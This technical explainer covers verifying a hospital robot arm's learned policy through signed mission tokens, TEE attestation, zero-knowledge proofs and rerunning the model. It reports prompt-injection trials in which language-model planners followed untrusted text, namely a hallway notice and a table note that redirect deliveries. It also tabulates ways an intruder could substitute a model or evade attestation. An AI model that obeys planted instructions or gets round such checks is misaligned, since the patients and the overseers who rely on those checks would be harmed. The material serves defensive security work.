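VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* says the developers planned a fix for version 0.6.0. Hugging Face's announcement of that version, *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this flaw. MITRE's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) gives the date of public disclosure but lists no fixed version. The phrase "up to 0.5.1" doesn't show that 0.6.0 is safe, because the record has used it since April, before 0.6.0 existed. Until someone confirms the fix, a hospital should assume that the flaw remains and keep such a server off any shared network.

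Processing incoming data more safely would be only a partial fix. It would stop a stranger from running programs on the server, but without authentication the server would still accept observations from anyone.

According to The Hacker News, LeRobot's technical lead, Steven Palma, told users that deployment security had not been a strong focus because the project had mainly been a tool for research and prototypes. That explanation is reasonable for a laboratory tool, but a prototype's software can easily end up on a working robot.

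### From a signed program to a signed mission

A valid server signature shows that a command came from the server, but not that anyone wanted the robot to carry it out. A person's signature can help show whether anyone did.

For a robot that follows a fixed program, the person can sign the program. In the 2021 workflow study, a separate service signs the finished sequence of steps, along with settings such as speed, and the robot has the signature checked before it starts. The researchers demonstrated this on a mobile robot with an arm. The signature protects the program between approval and use, which may be months apart.

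A learned policy computes each movement from what the cameras show at that moment, so there is no finished sequence to sign in advance. An authorised person can sign only the limits of the job, in a mission token that states what a robot may do, with what, where and until when.

*AuthGuard-R* proposes such a token for robots whose plans come from a language model. For the vial arm, its main fields might look like this:

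| Field | Vial arm |
|---|---|
| Robot | vial-arm-1 |
| Issuer | The pharmacist |
| Actions | Pick up, put down |
| Object | Vial A |
| Regions | Centre of the table, tray 3 |
| Limits | At most 0.25 m/s |
| Conditions | Tray 3 is present and empty |
| Expiry | 12:00 |
| Nonce | A number used only for this mission |
| Risk policy | One approver |
| Version | 1 |

The pharmacist writes the request in ordinary language, and software turns it into these fields. A language model may help, but the pharmacist has to confirm the result before signing it. If she asks for the vial to go "in the tray by the window" and there are two trays there, the software must prompt her to choose one. The software keeps her original sentence as an explanation, but only the structured fields control the robot.

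The token has to be narrow enough to rule out the exchange of vials A and B. A token that listed all ten vials under objects and all ten trays under regions would permit all 100 combinations of vial and tray, including the exchange. The hospital would have to issue one token per vial or add conditions that tie each vial to its tray.

Riskier actions can require more signatures. AuthGuard-R assigns each action a risk score and requires one approval below a first threshold, two below a second, and a larger preset number above that. The hospital might require two approvals for a vial of morphine. The risk rules are part of a signed document, so the planner can't lower a score by describing the action differently.

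### Source labels and two gates

In AuthGuard-R's main example, a robot has to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera captures a notice that the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The language model treats this as a change of plan and computes a safe route to Station 103. The notice may be true, but no authorised person has changed the destination.

To prevent this, the system labels each piece of information with one of eight sources: operator, supervisor, trusted sensor, camera, audio, retrieved document, memory or model. Each field of the mission has its own rule for which sources may set it. Only the operator or a supervisor may set the destination. A trusted sensor may update the robot's position, and the camera may report that a door is closed, but neither can change where the package goes. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator signs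 a new version of the mission.

The labels record where information entered the system, not whether it is true, so a trusted sensor that reports a false position still gets the correct label. They also don't identify which model is running, because everything the planner outputs is labelled "model".

Each proposed action then has to pass two gates:

execute a only if G_A(s, a, t) = 1 and G_S(s, a) = 1.

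The authorisation gate, G_A, verifies the token's signature, expiry and robot name, and checks that action a is within the mission in state s at time t. G_S is an ordinary safety check. The route to Station 103 passes G_S but fails G_A. A command to deliver the package to Station 101 at a dangerous speed might pass G_A but fail G_S.

AuthGuard-R includes a proof that an attacker can get an unauthorised action through G_A only by forging a signature or finding two missions with the same hash. The proof assumes that the gate's software, its information about the robot's state and its list of used tokens are correct, and that each action has an accurate description.

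This last assumption is hard for a VLA model to meet. A language model may output "put vial A in tray 7", which the gate can compare with the token. The vial arm's policy outputs 50 sets of numbers, with no explicit reference to the vial or the tray. The hospital could identify the vial with a barcode reader and allow the gripper to open only above the tray specified in the token. Trays 3 and 7 are 600 mm apart, so even a rough position estimate would distinguish them. But the gate would then decide only at the end of the movement, and no one has tested AuthGuard-R with such a policy.

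### What the trials of AuthGuard-R found

Its developers began by hand-writing eleven unauthorised but physically safe actions, such as delivering to the wrong place, taking the wrong object or reusing an old token. A safety check alone admitted all eleven, and the two gates together refused them all. The first result was certain because the developers had designed every action to be safe. It shows that a safe action can be unauthorised, but not how often this happens.

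They then gave two language models a mission, along with text from an untrusted source that tried to change it. The text came either from fixed templates or from a second model that revised it after each response:

| Planner | Source of the text | Planner followed it | Gate refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Templates | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Second model | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
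| Qwen2.5 7B | Templates | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Second model | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |
| Total | | 109 of 240 | 109 of 109 |

The Qwen planner followed the templates in 83% of trials and the Claude planner in 18%. A hospital that relied on its planner to resist such text could therefore lose most of its protection by changing models. The gate refused every deviation from either planner.

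The perfect score is less informative than it looks, because the gate applies fixed rules and the trials repeated the same few situations. The deviations fell into five kinds: 29 wrong objects, 23 excessive settings such as speed, 22 cases in which the planner took untrusted text for an instruction, 18 places outside the permitted area and 17 wrong goals. The live trials also included text meant to cause a sixth kind, the use of a tool or sensor that the mission didn't include. Neither planner ever complied, so these trials did not test the gate's rule against this, though one of the hand-built cases did.

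There is even less evidence on unnecessary refusals. The gate accepted all seven legitimate actions in the hand-built set. Even if those seven were a random sample of a robot's normal work, the true refusal rate could be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence.

In one early run, the robot was supposed to return to its base only when its battery was low, but nobody had written this condition into the mission. The planner sent the robot back when its battery was not low, and the gate allowed the action. After the developers added the condition, the gate refused the same action. Likewise, if the pharmacist signs a token for tray 7 when she meant tray 3, the gate will enforce her mistake.

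The developers call the results preliminary. They tested written plans, without a simulator or a robot, and they misled the planners rather than replacing them. In theory, replacing a planner would make no difference to the gate, because the proof covers an attacker who chooses every action the planner proposes. But the trials provide no evidence on how a substituted model would behave or how much harm it could do within its permission.

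### HDP-P and the chain of delegation

Helixar Labs' *HDP-P* ("Human Delegation Provenance, Physical", 2026) proposes another kind of mission token, for robots that receive instructions through several layers of software. For example, a person might instruct a language model, which instructs a VLA model, which moves an arm. The token records who gave the original permission, how many times software may pass it on, and whether it extends to other robots.

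HDP-P sorts actions by how hard they are to undo:

| Class | Effect | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fully reversible | Reading a sensor | Basic token |
| 1 | Reversible with effort | Moving an object | Token for physical actions |
| 2 | Normally irreversible | Dispensing a fluid | The person confirms just before the action |
| 3 | Irreversible and potentially harmful | A surgical incision | Explicit permission and two people's confirmation |

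Putting a vial in a tray is class 1, since a pharmacist can move it back. If the arm also injected the medicine into an infusion bag, that step would be at least class 2. When no confirmation arrives in time, the robot has to stop safely. Requiring confirmation works for rare actions, but someone who had to confirm 200 injections a day might soon approve them without looking.

HDP-P's token also covers the model directly, which AuthGuard-R's does not. It includes a hash of the approved policy's weights, and the software that coordinates the robot must compare this hash with the running policy. In one of Helixar Labs' scenarios, this comparison exposes a vehicle's altered route-planning model before the vehicle enters service.

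The comparison is only as reliable as the software that makes it, and an intruder may control that software. The draft recommends security hardware for proving a robot's identity and refers to existing work on attestation, but leaves open which format to use. The hash also covers only the weights, not the scaling statistics.

The two proposals would fail differently if the trays were swapped. HDP-P's sample token, for an industrial arm, permits picking and placing anywhere outside two excluded zones, at up to 50 N and 0.25 m/s, but doesn't list objects or destinations. A similar token for the vial arm would therefore permit every wrong tray, although the hash might expose the substituted model. AuthGuard-R's token would rule out the wrong tray but contains nothing about the model.

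HDP-P is a first draft, and Helixar Labs has published no trials comparable to AuthGuard-R's. It has published a demonstration in which the software blocks an injected command from a language model, and several scenarios it describes as hypothetical.

### When the mission is valid but the model is not, and the reverse

Suppose the pharmacist has signed ten tokens, one per vial, and someone then replaces the approved model. If the new model tries to put vial A in tray 7, the authorisation gate blocks the action. This prevents the harm but doesn't reveal that the model was replaced. The log shows an attempt to use the wrong tray, which the approved model could also have made by mistake, so the hospital might spend a week looking for a faulty camera.

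A more careful substitute would stay within the limits set by the tokens. One of the ten vials may spend only 30 minutes outside the refrigerator, and the approved model has learned to place it first. The substituted model places it last, 50 minutes later. The vial goes into the correct tray before noon, at a permitted speed, and every signature is valid. The pharmacist could have set an earlier expiry for that vial if she had thought of it, but she may have been relying on the approved model to place it first without knowing it.

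An approved model can also lose its permission to act, even without an intruder. If a delivery arrives late, the model may still be working at 12:01, after the tokens expired at noon. Its weights and scaling statistics still match the manifest exactly, but it no longer has permission to move anything. The interruption might annoy hospital staff, but the pharmacist may have chosen noon because the patients' prescriptions change then.

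The approved model can also deviate from its mission while the token is still valid. Someone might put a note on the table saying that tray 3 is broken and that its vials should go in tray 7. If the model follows the note, the command comes from the right model on the right server but is still unauthorised. All 109 deviations in the AuthGuard-R trials also came from the intended models, so a check on which model was running would have passed every one.

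## Attesting that the approved model computed the command

To check which model computed a command, the arm needs evidence that an intruder on the server cannot forge. Software alone cannot provide it, because whoever controls the server can change the software. Attestation therefore starts with a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the server's processor, where ordinary programs cannot read it.

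### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer certifies the chip's key, so anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check a signature made with that key. The chip also needs a reliable way to identify the running software before it signs anything.

The usual method is for each program to hash the next one before starting it. When a server starts, code fixed in the chip measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system, and the operating system can measure the program that runs the policy. The chip adds each measurement m to a register r that software cannot overwrite:

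r ← H(r ∥ m),

where H is a hash function and ∥ joins two strings. The final value depends on every measurement and on their order. If an intruder installs a false bootloader, the fixed code measures it before it runs. The false bootloader can add further measurements but cannot remove its own, so the register ends up with an unexpected value.

A measured start-up doesn't cover what happens later. An administrator who logs in afterwards may be able to change a running program's memory without changing the register. A TEE prevents this by blocking the rest of the server, including its operating system and administrators, from accessing a protected region of memory.

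On many servers, the TEE holds a whole virtual machine. PAL*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield et al., 2026) describes how such a machine proves its contents with Intel's TDX. The processor measures the virtual machine when the server creates it. When the software inside requests an attestation report, the processor combines the measurement with a small field that the software fills in, and adds a message authentication code. Outsiders can't check the authentication code, so a separate protected program verifies it and issues a signature that they can check.

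The field that the software fills in can hold a hash of several values, such as a nonce, the policy's hash and a public key. This lets a report about a virtual machine serve as evidence about the policy inside it.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, better known as RFC 9334, name the parties to such an exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols, published the document for information and not as a standard. Its main roles apply to the vial arm as follows:

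| Role | Task | For the vial arm |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The server in the next room |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with expected values | A hospital computer that holds the approved manifest |
| Relying party | Acts on the verifier's result | The actuator gate |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The processor's manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The people who sign the manifest |

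One of the document's use cases resembles the pharmacy. Equipment that could cause physical harm, such as a power grid or a chemical plant, accepts commands only from devices and applications that pass attestation. The use case doesn't mention learned models, but a policy server is one such device.

The verifier and the gate could be the same machine, but separating them lets the gate run less code. Intel, AMD and Arm each have their own report format, and the extra code needed to read them all could contain more flaws. Birkholz and colleagues describe a passport model, in which the attester sends its report to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the relying party, which here is the gate. The gate then has to recognise only the verifier's signature.

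In the background-check model, the gate instead receives the report and forwards it to the verifier. This gives the gate a fresh verdict each time, but the arm stops whenever the verifier is unreachable. A passport that lasts an hour lets the arm work through a short network failure, but it can delay a revocation by up to an hour.

### The protocol, step by step

The protocol below uses the passport model and combines steps that researchers have built or proposed separately. No one appears to have published a complete version for robot commands.

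1. The server creates a TEE that contains the loader, a small program that will load and run the policy. The processor measures the loader before it starts. Call this measurement L.
2. The loader copies the manifest and all the policy's files into protected memory and hashes the copies. If a file is missing, changed or not on the list, the loader stops. Otherwise it computes P, the hash of the manifest.
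3. The loader creates a new key pair. The private key, sk, never leaves protected memory. The public key, pk, can.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, N. The loader obtains a separate signed report, G, from the graphics processor. The server's processor then signs a report that contains L and H(N, P, pk, G).
5. The verifier checks the processor's signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also compares L and P with the approved values and checks N and G. If everything matches, it signs a certificate for pk.
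6. The gate checks the verifier's signature and stores pk until the certificate expires.
7. For each chunk, the arm sends the policy's inputs, x_n, with a counter value n and an expiry t_n. The inputs are the camera images, the joint angles and the instruction. The loader refuses any counter value it has already used. It then runs the policy and signs the resulting actions, A_n, with sk.
8. The gate passes the chunk on to the other checks only if the signature is valid under pk, n is the current counter value, neither t_n nor the certificate has expired, and P and H(x_n) match its own records.

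The protocol has three signed messages:

| Message | Signed by | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The server's processor | L, H(N, P, pk, G) |
| Certificate | The verifier | Name of the arm, P, pk, expiry of the certificate |
| Chunk | The loader, with sk | Name of the arm, n, t_n, P, H(x_n), A_n |

In step 2, the loader hashes the copies in memory. If it hashed the files on disk instead, an intruder could replace a file after the loader hashed it but before the loader read the weights. Chantasantitam and colleagues measure data at the time of use for the same reason.

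The arm sets the expiry in step 7, so the gate can compare it with the arm's own clock. If the loader set it, the arm would depend on the server's clock, which an intruder might change.

The input hash ties each chunk to one observation. Without it, an intruder could feed the policy yesterday's images, in which tray 3 was empty, and the signature on the resulting chunk would still be valid. Hashing three images of 224 by 224 pixels, about 450 kilobytes in total, takes less than half a millisecond on a processor that hashes 1 GB per second.

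### Where a substituted model fails

In the earlier example of signed commands, an intruder replaced the model file at 10:00, and by 10:01 the server was signing the new model's chunks with the old key. Under this protocol, the arm would still be receiving chunks from the approved policy at 10:01, because that policy is already in protected memory. The new file has no effect until the TEE restarts. The loader then finds that the file's hash is wrong and stops, which also stops the arm.

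A more determined intruder could try other ways in:

| What the intruder tries | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Combining the approved weights with other scaling statistics | The statistics file doesn't match the manifest (step 2) |
| Writing a new manifest that lists the substituted model | P is not an approved value (step 5) |
| Removing the hash check from the loader | L is not an approved value (step 5) |
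| Sending last week's report | The report contains the wrong nonce (step 5) |
| Attaching a different public key to a genuine report | The report contains a hash of the original key (step 5) |
| Running the substituted model outside the TEE | It can't use sk, so its signatures fail (step 8) |
| Requesting ten chunks for one observation and forwarding the most convenient | The loader uses each counter value only once (step 7) |

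In the last attempt, the intruder uses the approved model. The trajectories of a policy like π0 vary from run to run, so one who could choose among ten of them would have some control over the arm. Restarting the TEE resets the loader's counter, but it also creates a new key, which the gate won't accept without a new certificate.

The technician's laptop, with its exact copy of the policy, would fail too, because it has no sk.

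### Why one report can cover thousands of chunks

The vial arm receives about 28,800 chunks in an eight-hour shift, but the processor may sign only one report in that time. The signatures on the chunks count as evidence because of what that report establishes. A valid chunk signature requires sk, which only the loader holds, and this loader signs only what the policy computes. If a flaw in the loader leaks sk, a valid signature no longer shows that the policy computed the chunk, and the gate can accept forged chunks until it stops accepting pk.

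*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) measured both kinds of signature on a server with Intel TDX. A hardware report took about 4 ms, and a signature with a key held in the TEE took about 0.1 ms. For 28,800 chunks, hardware reports would take about 115 seconds in total, and signatures with the TEE-held key about 3 seconds.

Even the slower option would be practical for the vial arm, which already waits 86 ms for each chunk. Hashing the policy every time would take too long, because three billion weights at two bytes each make a 6 GB file, which takes six seconds to hash at 1 GB per second. The key lets the loader hash the file once, at the start, and still tie every later chunk to that hash.

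A certificate should expire. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) recommends treating access to sensitive assets as a renewable lease, which ends when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. If the verifier requested a new report every minute, the reports would take about two seconds of processor time per shift, and the hospital could revoke a policy within a minute. But each report would repeat the P that the loader computed at the start, so it would not show that the weights in memory were still the same.

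### The closest systems

Researchers have built systems that carry out large parts of this protocol, but none of them was for motor commands.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses developers who falsely advertise the safety checks on their chat agents. Its system runs the guardrail inside a TEE on Amazon's cloud, in a wrapper program that handles everything going into and out of the agent. For an input x and a response r, the TEE signs the program's measurement and the hash H(x, r). A user can verify both without seeing the developer's private agent.

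The researchers then tampered with the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the attestation report in 100 and the response in another 100. Verification detected the tampering every time.

Unlike the protocol above, this system creates a new hardware report for each response. Creating the report took 98 ms, and checking it took 5 ms. That 103 ms delay is acceptable in a chat, but it would more than double the vial arm's delay per chunk. Running inside the TEE also made the guardrails and responses 25% to 38% slower.

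Proof-of-Guardrail would also miss a substituted model. In the tests, the language model ran at an outside provider. The measurement covered the program that called the provider, so the provider could have replaced the model without changing the measurement.

KNOX lets a verifier check that the claimed model produced a given output. It hashes the model's weights w once per run, and for each call it signs H(w, x, y), where x is the input and y the output, together with evidence from the graphics processor.

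Duddu and colleagues designed KNOX for regulators who want to observe software agents before their release. A planner lists the tool calls a task should need, such as reading a file and then sending an email, and a monitor inside the TEE blocks anything else. In tests with three language models, the monitor blocked every attempted departure from the list. The tools were simulated functions that returned placeholder responses.

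KNOX added 18 to 53 ms per task, mostly to build a detailed record of the run. The reported overhead is below 1% because the tasks took between 2.8 and 231 seconds, but adding even 18 ms to each chunk would lengthen the vial arm's wait by about a fifth. A robot could leave out most of the record and keep the 0.1 ms signature. These figures exclude the overhead of running the model inside a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at less than 7%, based on earlier benchmarks.

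*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) produces something very close to the signed chunk in step 7, but on a microcontroller, the kind of small chip found in sensors. After each run of a neural network, a protected part of the chip signs the program, a counter, the model's identifier, the settings and the output. The verifier rejects output from a different model. The measured program also reads the camera directly, so malware elsewhere on the chip can't insert a false image.

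The procedure added 0.83 ms, or 0.07%, to a demonstration that classified camera images, which implies that a run took about 1.2 seconds. The chip has a single core and ignores all interrupts during a run to prevent tampering, so it could not also update a motor 1,000 times per second. It also could not hold a policy with billions of weights. A more realistic use would be a small network that stops a machine when a hand appears in view.

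### Proposals at the IETF

Two individual Internet-Drafts from 2026 cover parts of the protocol, but neither is a standard. Internet-Drafts are working documents that anyone may submit to the IETF, and they expire after six months unless someone updates them.

*Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes shared names for the facts in an AI agent's attestation. These facts include a model identifier, a hash of the weights and architecture, and the interfaces the agent may use. A trusted layer beneath the agent supplies the model's hash, so the agent doesn't have to attest to its own model.

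Entries can contain other entries, so a humanoid like Figure's, with three networks between camera and motor, could report a separate hash for each network. The vial arm would need an additional field for scaling statistics, because none of the proposed fields covers them. Messous works at Huawei. The February 2026 version of the draft expired on 27 August.

An attested program may issue a harmless command now and a dangerous one a minute later, and its attestation would be the same for both. Das (2026), in *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads*, therefore proposes that a command, such as opening a valve to 80%, should have no effect until a validator has approved that exact command.

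The validator signs a short-lived permission that contains the hash of the command, a reference to the attestation result, the intended recipient, an expiry and a nonce. The final gate hashes the command it has received and compares the two hashes, so a permission to open the valve to 80% cannot be used to open it fully. The gate accepts each nonce only once. Attestation is slow, so it runs beforehand and the validator uses the stored result.

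Das also specifies a trial version for payments, with ten test cases. In one, someone changes the amount from 100 to 100,000 after approval, and the gate has to refuse. The September 2026 version reports no working code or measured delays, and it expires in March 2027. For a learned policy, the validator would have the same problem as AuthGuard-R's authorisation gate, because a chunk doesn't name a vial or a tray.

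A third document, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), has more standing because an IETF working group has adopted it. It sets out what the group wants from a future protocol that combines attestation with encrypted connections. An AI agent should present fresh evidence of its current settings and permissions before it takes a high-impact action. That evidence should be tied to the connection in use, so that an attacker can't present a report from another, healthy machine.

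The working group's draft also covers attestation in the opposite direction, in which an industrial controller proves its own integrity before an operator sends it a critical command. In the pharmacy, the gate could do this before the pharmacist sends it a mission token, since a compromised gate could ignore the token.

### What the hospital has to trust

The hospital can't inspect the inside of a processor, so it has to trust the manufacturer. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's counterpart of Intel TDX, lists the design's assumptions. These include that AMD, the chip's internal software, and the cryptography can be trusted, and that whoever physically holds the machine won't tamper with it.

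Anyone who obtains a processor's signing secret can produce a valid report for any model. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root of that secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Researchers have also shown since 2025 that someone with physical access to a server can extract secrets from current TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that fixing this requires changing the processor hardware.

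A locked server room therefore remains part of the defence. The hospital should also limit which machines its verifier accepts. If the verifier accepted any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could buy one, extract its secret at home and sign a report for a substituted model. Birkholz and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which the verifier stores the keys of particular machines, such as those on the owner's premises. A delivery robot is harder to protect because strangers can reach its computer.

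The graphics processor needs its own protection because it does most of the policy's calculations. Chantasantitam and colleagues trust the graphics processor's hardware but not, by default, its link to the TEE. The TEE must obtain a signed report from the graphics processor to confirm that the processor is configured as expected. In their prototype, which used an NVIDIA H100, attestation added less than 11% to the time taken by common language model operations.

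According to Microsoft, someone who controls the host computer may be able to read or change the decrypted weights unless the whole path is protected. If they changed the weights, the main processor would still issue a genuine report with the correct P, but the graphics card would compute chunks from the altered weights. Step 4 therefore includes G.

The contents of memory can also change after the loader measures them. A TEE keeps other programs out but does not correct flaws in the loader. If a malformed camera image made the loader overwrite some of the weights, the altered policy's chunks would still carry valid signatures and the old P.

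Mihalcea writes that, to the working group's knowledge, no current system guarantees that a machine stays in an acceptable state after the check. Frequent attestation shortens the period of exposure but can't eliminate it. For the vial arm, restarting the TEE every night would be an easy precaution, because the loader would then read and hash the policy again. Keeping the loader small also helps, because it is then easier to examine for flaws.

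### What current robot computers can attest

The prototypes with Intel TDX and the H100 show that existing server hardware can run the protocol. There are fewer hardware options for a policy that runs on the robot itself.

NVIDIA's on-board Jetson computers already have the first links of the chain. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, code fixed in the chip checks the start-up software against keys stored in write-once fuses. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes a firmware version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard component that stores and signs measurements. The Jetson Thor and Orin series can run this version inside a TEE on the main processor.

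NVIDIA's *Device-Side Operations* explains how to generate the expected measurements and compare them by hand or with an attestation server. The measurements cover start-up components such as the bootloader, but not the model. A robot developer could add the model by having the operating system measure it before loading it. That would reveal a replaced file, but someone with administrator rights could still alter the model in memory afterwards.

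Preventing such changes would require a TEE that includes the graphics processor, which the Jetson Thor seems to lack. In the forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor*, someone replied that this protection seems to be unsupported on Thor and is only for separate graphics cards. A brief forum answer is weak evidence, so a developer should confirm it with NVIDIA before designing a robot around it.

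The robot's manufacturer also has to install a separate identity certificate for each firmware TPM during production, as NVIDIA explains. Without that certificate, a verifier has no basis for trusting the TPM's signatures.

### What a valid attestation leaves open

Even if every step succeeds and the gate receives a chunk with a valid signature from the approved policy, the policy may be wrong. If it misplaces 20 vials in every 10,000, all 20 mistakes arrive with valid signatures. The guide to AMD's technology says of software in general that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct."

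The content-safety guard in Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail tests recognised only 54% of unsafe examples, but a proof that the guard had run would also be valid for the examples it missed. The researchers warn developers not to advertise such a proof as proof of safety.

Attestation also can't expose tampering that happened before the hospital approved the policy, because the manifest would list the altered file. Microsoft addresses this by applying attestation to the system that built the model, so that each file comes with evidence of its origin and the data used to make it. This would expose a change made between training and delivery, but not trays mislabelled by mistake in the training data.

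Finally, the approved policy may respond to misleading inputs, such as the note on the table that redirects vials from tray 3 to tray 7. H(x_n) identifies the images the policy received, but it can't establish whether the note is true. If the arm stores its images, though, an investigator can match them to the signed chunk and confirm that the note was in view when the policy computed the movement to tray 7.

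## Evidence without trusted hardware: proofs, recomputation and watermarks

Attestation is only as reliable as the processor that signs the report, and the computer on board a robot may not be able to attest its policy at all. The hospital could instead look for evidence that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. The server could supply a mathematical proof, a second machine could rerun the policy, or the developer could hide a mark in the policy's behaviour and check for it later.

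### A commitment, a proof and a check

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, as Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, explain. For the vial arm, the prover would be the server and the verifier would be the gate. The statement would be that the approved weights turn these images, this instruction and this random noise into these 50 actions. The procedure has three steps:

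1. **Commitment.** The developer computes a short value from the weights, and the hospital records it. Nobody can later find different weights that match it.
2. **Proof.** The server runs the policy and computes a proof that the actions follow from the committed weights and the arm's inputs.
3. **Check.** The gate tests the proof against the commitment, the inputs and the actions. It doesn't need the weights.

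The check can take less work than the computation because a random test exposes a wrong result. Suppose the server claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 4,096 rows and columns. Computing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random vector v and test whether

Cv = A(Bv),

which takes about 50 million. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion and more elaborate tests of this kind for every layer of a language model. The server must fix its results before it learns the random values, or it could choose an error that passes.

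An intruder who controls the whole server still can't produce a valid proof for a substituted model's chunk without breaking the cryptography. This guarantee is stronger than attestation's, but it requires exact arithmetic, which ordinary floating-point programs don't provide. Their rounding varies with the software and, as Solberg explains, even with the number of requests processed together. The system therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only integers and fixes every rounding step. In one test, the integer version's most likely next word matched the original's in only 86.3% of positions. An integer version of the vial policy would therefore need its own manifest, as a compressed one would. No one appears to have measured how such rounding affects a robot's actions.

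Solberg's proofs are also not yet zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would expose a secret model. The vial arm computes 28,800 chunks in a shift, so proving every chunk would pass that number within one shift. The leak wouldn't matter if the hospital already had the weights, but a developer who sells access to a secret policy would object.

### Proving times and the one-second chunk

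No one appears to have published a proof for a chunk from a VLA model. The closest evidence comes from language models, which use the same kind of network, the transformer, and process text in small pieces called tokens.

*Jolt Atlas* (2026) gives a time for a toy model on a laptop, and *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) gives a time for one block of a transformer, which usually has dozens. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers models with one to two billion parameters. Solberg proved a 32-billion-parameter model on one graphics card. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic for a 400.7-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token.

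| Source | Model | Computation | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas*, February | 0.25 million parameters | One run | 14 s |
| *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, July | One transformer block | One run | 40.9 s |
| *zkLLMPoT*, October | 1 to 2 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 41 to 59 s |
| Solberg, November | 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 400.7 billion parameters | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | about 221 s |

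The last of these times follows from FlashProve's rate of about 111 tokens per second. *NanoZK* (2026) projects about two minutes for GPT-2, a small, old language model, based on measurements of smaller components.

The vial arm executes a chunk in one second. In *zkLLMPoT*, proving time rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as the models grew 104-fold, so a policy with three billion weights might take a little over a minute. Solberg's results give a lower estimate. Proofs for the 32-billion-parameter model took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. At that ratio, a proof for π0's 73 ms of computing would take 3.0 to 3.7 seconds. The real ratio would probably be higher, because the graphics card works less efficiently on short computations. Checking the proof for the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 19 more seconds on one processor core.

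Even by the optimistic estimate, generating proofs is too slow. Carrying a vial to its tray takes three chunks, so waiting for proofs would add at least nine seconds to a movement that takes two and a half seconds. At a minute per proof, the wait would add more than three minutes. Proofs that cover only a few random parts of the computation can take milliseconds, but a single such proof may miss a false result.

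Proofs are more practical as an audit. The arm could store the inputs and actions of every chunk, and the hospital could demand proofs for a random sample after the shift. At one proof per minute, a single prover running continuously could cover 1,440 chunks a day, or 5% of a shift. If a substituted model ran all day, the first proof request would expose it. If it computed only the three chunks that moved vial A to tray 7, the chance of sampling at least one of them would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

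An audit also needs a low false-alarm rate. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which covers commercial language-model services, reports no rejections of honest computations in several million hardware tests.

A proof may not be worth using if the verifier has the weights. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, checking the proof of one block took 0.18 seconds, while repeating the block's computation took 0.09 seconds.

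### Rerunning the policy on a second machine

Suppose the hospital sets up a second server with its own copy of the approved policy and a different administrator. The arm sends its images, joint angles and instruction to both servers, and the gate compares the two chunks before the arm moves. The check adds little to the 86 ms that the arm already waits, because the servers work at the same time and comparing 50 actions of seven numbers each takes negligible time.

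The hospital now has to trust that nobody has replaced the policy on both servers. If it trusted the second server completely, it could let that server control the arm. The comparison is useful when the hospital can't fully trust either machine, or when one well-protected machine checks samples from many arms.

Two servers with identical hardware, software and settings can often reproduce each other's results exactly. With different graphics cards, their rounding differs slightly, so the gate needs a tolerance ε:

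max |aᵢ − a′ᵢ| ≤ ε,

where a and a′ are the two chunks and i runs over their actions.

Randomness causes much larger differences. A policy like π0 starts each chunk from random noise, so two honest servers with different noise might send the arm around opposite sides of an obstacle. A tolerance wide enough to accept both paths would also accept many wrong ones. The arm can avoid this by choosing a random seed, the number from which a program generates its noise, and sending it to both servers with the images so that they start from the same noise. This also stops an intruder from generating several chunks with different noise and picking the most convenient one.

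The evidence for this method comes from language models, which also choose their output partly at random. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's text with a trusted rerun that uses the same seed, and detects compressed models, wrong sampling settings and simulated software faults. The seed determines nearly every word, so the provider has almost no freedom to change the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a shared-seed comparison that distinguishes a model compressed to 4 bits from the original with an AUROC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. OpenVLA outputs each action as seven tokens, so 300 tokens would be about 43 actions, less than one of the vial arm's chunks. The method is untested on robot actions.

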